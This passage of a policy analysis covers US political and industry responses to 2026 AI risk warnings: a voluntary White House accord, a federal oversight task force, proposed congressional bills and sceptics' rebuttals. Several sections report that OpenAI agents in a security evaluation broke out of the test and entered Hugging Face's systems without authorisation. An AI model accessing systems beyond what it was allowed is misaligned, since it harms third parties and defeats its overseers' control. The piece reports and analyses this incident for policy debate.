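The secrecy is a defeat for sceptics who want independent evaluation. The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Narayanan and Kapoor want transparency and audits partly because outsiders need evidence to decide how worried to be. The public may not find out if the government concludes that a model is dangerous or that the warnings were exaggerated.

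### "The robots will not be taking over"

Trump responded to the September warnings in a series of posts on 14 September, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump grouped fears about AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. In a call to Nvidia's Jensen Huang at the *All-In* summit that day, he told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

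Ng expressed a similar opinion in a Bloomberg interview, but he gave it three days after the posts, so it cannot have prompted them. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that he had been saying the same for years, including to a Senate forum in 2023. But Trump did not cite him or any other academic.

People who spoke to Trump directly are more likely to have influenced him. Huang said that safety was "an engineering problem, not a legal one", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, and Zuckerberg also opposed a coordinated slowdown. Sacks had described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. In the week before Trump's posts, Sacks and his *All-In* co-hosts suggested that the warnings were a coordinated campaign tied to the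 election, and Trump's posts followed the same line.

The evidence of influence is strongest for Sacks, Zuckerberg and Musk because of the May calls. Several news organisations reported the calls, and the reason Trump gave matches one of Sacks's known concerns. Trump did not name the callers as his reason, though, so their influence is plausible but undocumented. Huang's influence is also plausible, because he had access to Trump and a slowdown would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. All four, however, were pushing a president who already disliked regulation and wanted to beat China.

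### The accord

Fifteen days after the posts, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary promises about internal controls and audits. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Amodei among those who met Trump. Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

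On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) concluded that this would change little in the near future, though the order also asked for a proposed legal definition within 60 days. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY". Critics who focus on AI's present harms might find the renaming especially strange. They had long complained that grand names make people trust unreliable software too readily, and Trump, who shared their contempt for extinction talk, had adopted an even grander name.

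The administration then began to supervise the promises. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By 16 October the force had started work with a 120-day deadline and told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Officials and the companies met on 3 December and set dates (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

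- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce its controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The companies have agreed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". What happened at Hugging Face fits that description of unexpected access. An administration that called the fear of AI takeover a hoax thus got companies to guard against a small version of the same problem. But the companies hire their own auditors, and their own boards judge the results. In an interview two days after the signing, Gebru accused AI executives of lobbying to police themselves, which fits the arrangement well.

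### Congress before and after the election

Congress returned on 14 September, and the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, dozens of lawmakers from both parties were by then promoting proposals to regulate AI models. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Ted Cruz, who had tried to stop states from regulating AI in 2025, called the danger "scary stuff" on television. He hoped to make progress on a bill on nuclear and biological threats that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was preparing.

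Cruz's change was only partial. He and Sacks also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that support liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that emergency regulation would cause the US to lose the race with China, but another Republican, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.

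Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said the sudden interest arose because most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. That is not quite right, since Bengio and Russell had warned senators about catastrophic risk in 2023. But few people outside the room heard them, and a public resignation after a break-in at a real company was much harder to ignore.

Democrats had discussed creating a select committee on AI if they won the House. They won both chambers on 3 November and take control on 3 January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* and MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* describe the proposals they are likely to pursue. The table compares the main proposals and earlier bills with positions the sceptics had already taken.

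| Proposal | Backers | How it fits the sceptics' earlier positions |
|---|---|---|
| Work with government experts to test models for catastrophic risks | Klobuchar, with Cruz's interest | Ng and Thierer oppose rules on models; Narayanan and Kapoor accept some testing |
| Be able to slow or shut down the most powerful systems | Ted Lieu and others, from both parties | Li attacked a similar duty in California; Narayanan and Kapoor count circuit breakers as ordinary engineering |
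| Enforceable standards, independent audits and incident reports | Maria Cantwell | Close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want, and to some of DAIR's requests |
| Liability for harm that AI systems cause | Lori Trahan | DAIR asked for this in 2023; Li and Ng opposed liability for other people's misuse |
| A new federal agency | Ro Khanna, Abdul El-Sayed | Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators to one; Thierer wanted Congress to rule it out |
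| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Bernie Sanders, Yassamin Ansari | Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation; Gebru regards superintelligence as marketing |

Innovation-first sceptics stand to lose most from these plans. The change of control also makes a federal ban on state AI laws far less likely, according to National Law Review, because Democrats generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. Thierer's proposed learning period is unlikely to pass such a Congress. Rights-based critics gain from the same change, because Congress is now unlikely to override the laws in Colorado and Illinois.

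The Democrats' power will be limited at first. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so proposals that both parties support have the best chance. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a law was much more likely than people thought because a crisis could build enough support. National Law Review concluded more cautiously that a comprehensive law may stay out of reach without a major incident. Either way, further incidents would do more than further arguments to help supporters of regulation.

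Democrats do not need Trump's signature to hold hearings or order companies to hand over documents. In October, House Democrats on several committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Some of Trump's advisers from business will face questions too. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has promised to investigate Nvidia and its relationship with the Commerce Department, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

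### How the sceptics replied

At a conference in New Delhi, Ng called the Hugging Face incident a matter of "engineering problems to be solved", according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). He credited OpenAI with now taking the security of its agents much more seriously. He compared AI to aeroplanes, which nobody can control perfectly but engineers made safe by finding and fixing one problem after another.

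The comparison with aviation is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single failure proves AI uncontrollable, but it is weaker as an argument against regulation. Engineers made flying safe with the help of governments, which certify aircraft, investigate crashes and can ground a fleet.

Ng also said that nobody blames the hammer when someone dents a wall with it, and he warned that companies have reason to claim "my rogue AI did it". He wanted to hold the people who direct the AI responsible. This principle would be uncomfortable for the industry, because at Hugging Face the company that built the agents was also running them. Trahan's draft bill would make developers liable when a system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. Ng opposed making developers liable for other people's misuse, but his principle gives no reason to excuse them for their own tests.

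Narayanan and Kapoor recommended resilience and independent evaluation before the break-in at Hugging Face, and those recommendations fit the incident quite well. Hugging Face used AI to defend itself, which supports their case for wide access, and the incident also supports their demand that companies report serious failures. It gives less support to the idea that organisations will handle risky systems carefully because carelessness is expensive.

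Other critics objected to the language used about AI. Amber Sinha complained that phrases such as "rogue agency" make software sound as if it had a mind, and Ng similarly dismissed attempts to "ascribe AI with a soul". In Prospect, Philip Ball wrote that the industry itself had imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. Their objection is fair to some of September's headlines, but different wording would not make the break-in at Hugging Face less serious.

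The principles Li set out in Paris in 2025 lead to a similar conclusion. She advised governments to deal with AI as it is and ignore grand scenarios. AI agents have now left a test and entered another company's systems, so an official who followed her advice would regulate them, without needing to believe anything about machine consciousness.

### What the incidents test

The incidents bear most directly on whether companies can keep control of their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. But OpenAI's agents broke out during testing, when developers should catch such problems. The AI Futures Project had warned that ordinary security relies on defenders knowing who is friendly. In this case, the intruders came from a company that had not meant to attack anyone.

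Narayanan and Kapoor still have a reasonable defence. They never claimed that no control would fail, and engineers usually improve a control after it fails. The damage was limited, and the agents were taking part in a security evaluation, so their conduct is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary office work. But each repair has to work for more capable agents than the last, and nobody yet knows whether the repairs will come fast enough.

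In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk of attacks through software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep the better tools. Mythos is a test of that judgement, though Anthropic kept the assumption true for a time by giving the model to defenders first. The White House has exempted open-weight models from its review, so it may find out late if one of them catches up with Mythos.

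Neither incident is much evidence for or against the risk of extinction. Ng could reasonably point out that a break-in at a software platform falls far short of human extinction, and Coxon could reply that he was warning about systems that do not exist yet.

The incidents provide even less evidence about the claim that AI will change the economy slowly, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that attackers can move much faster than firms that have to reorganise their work.
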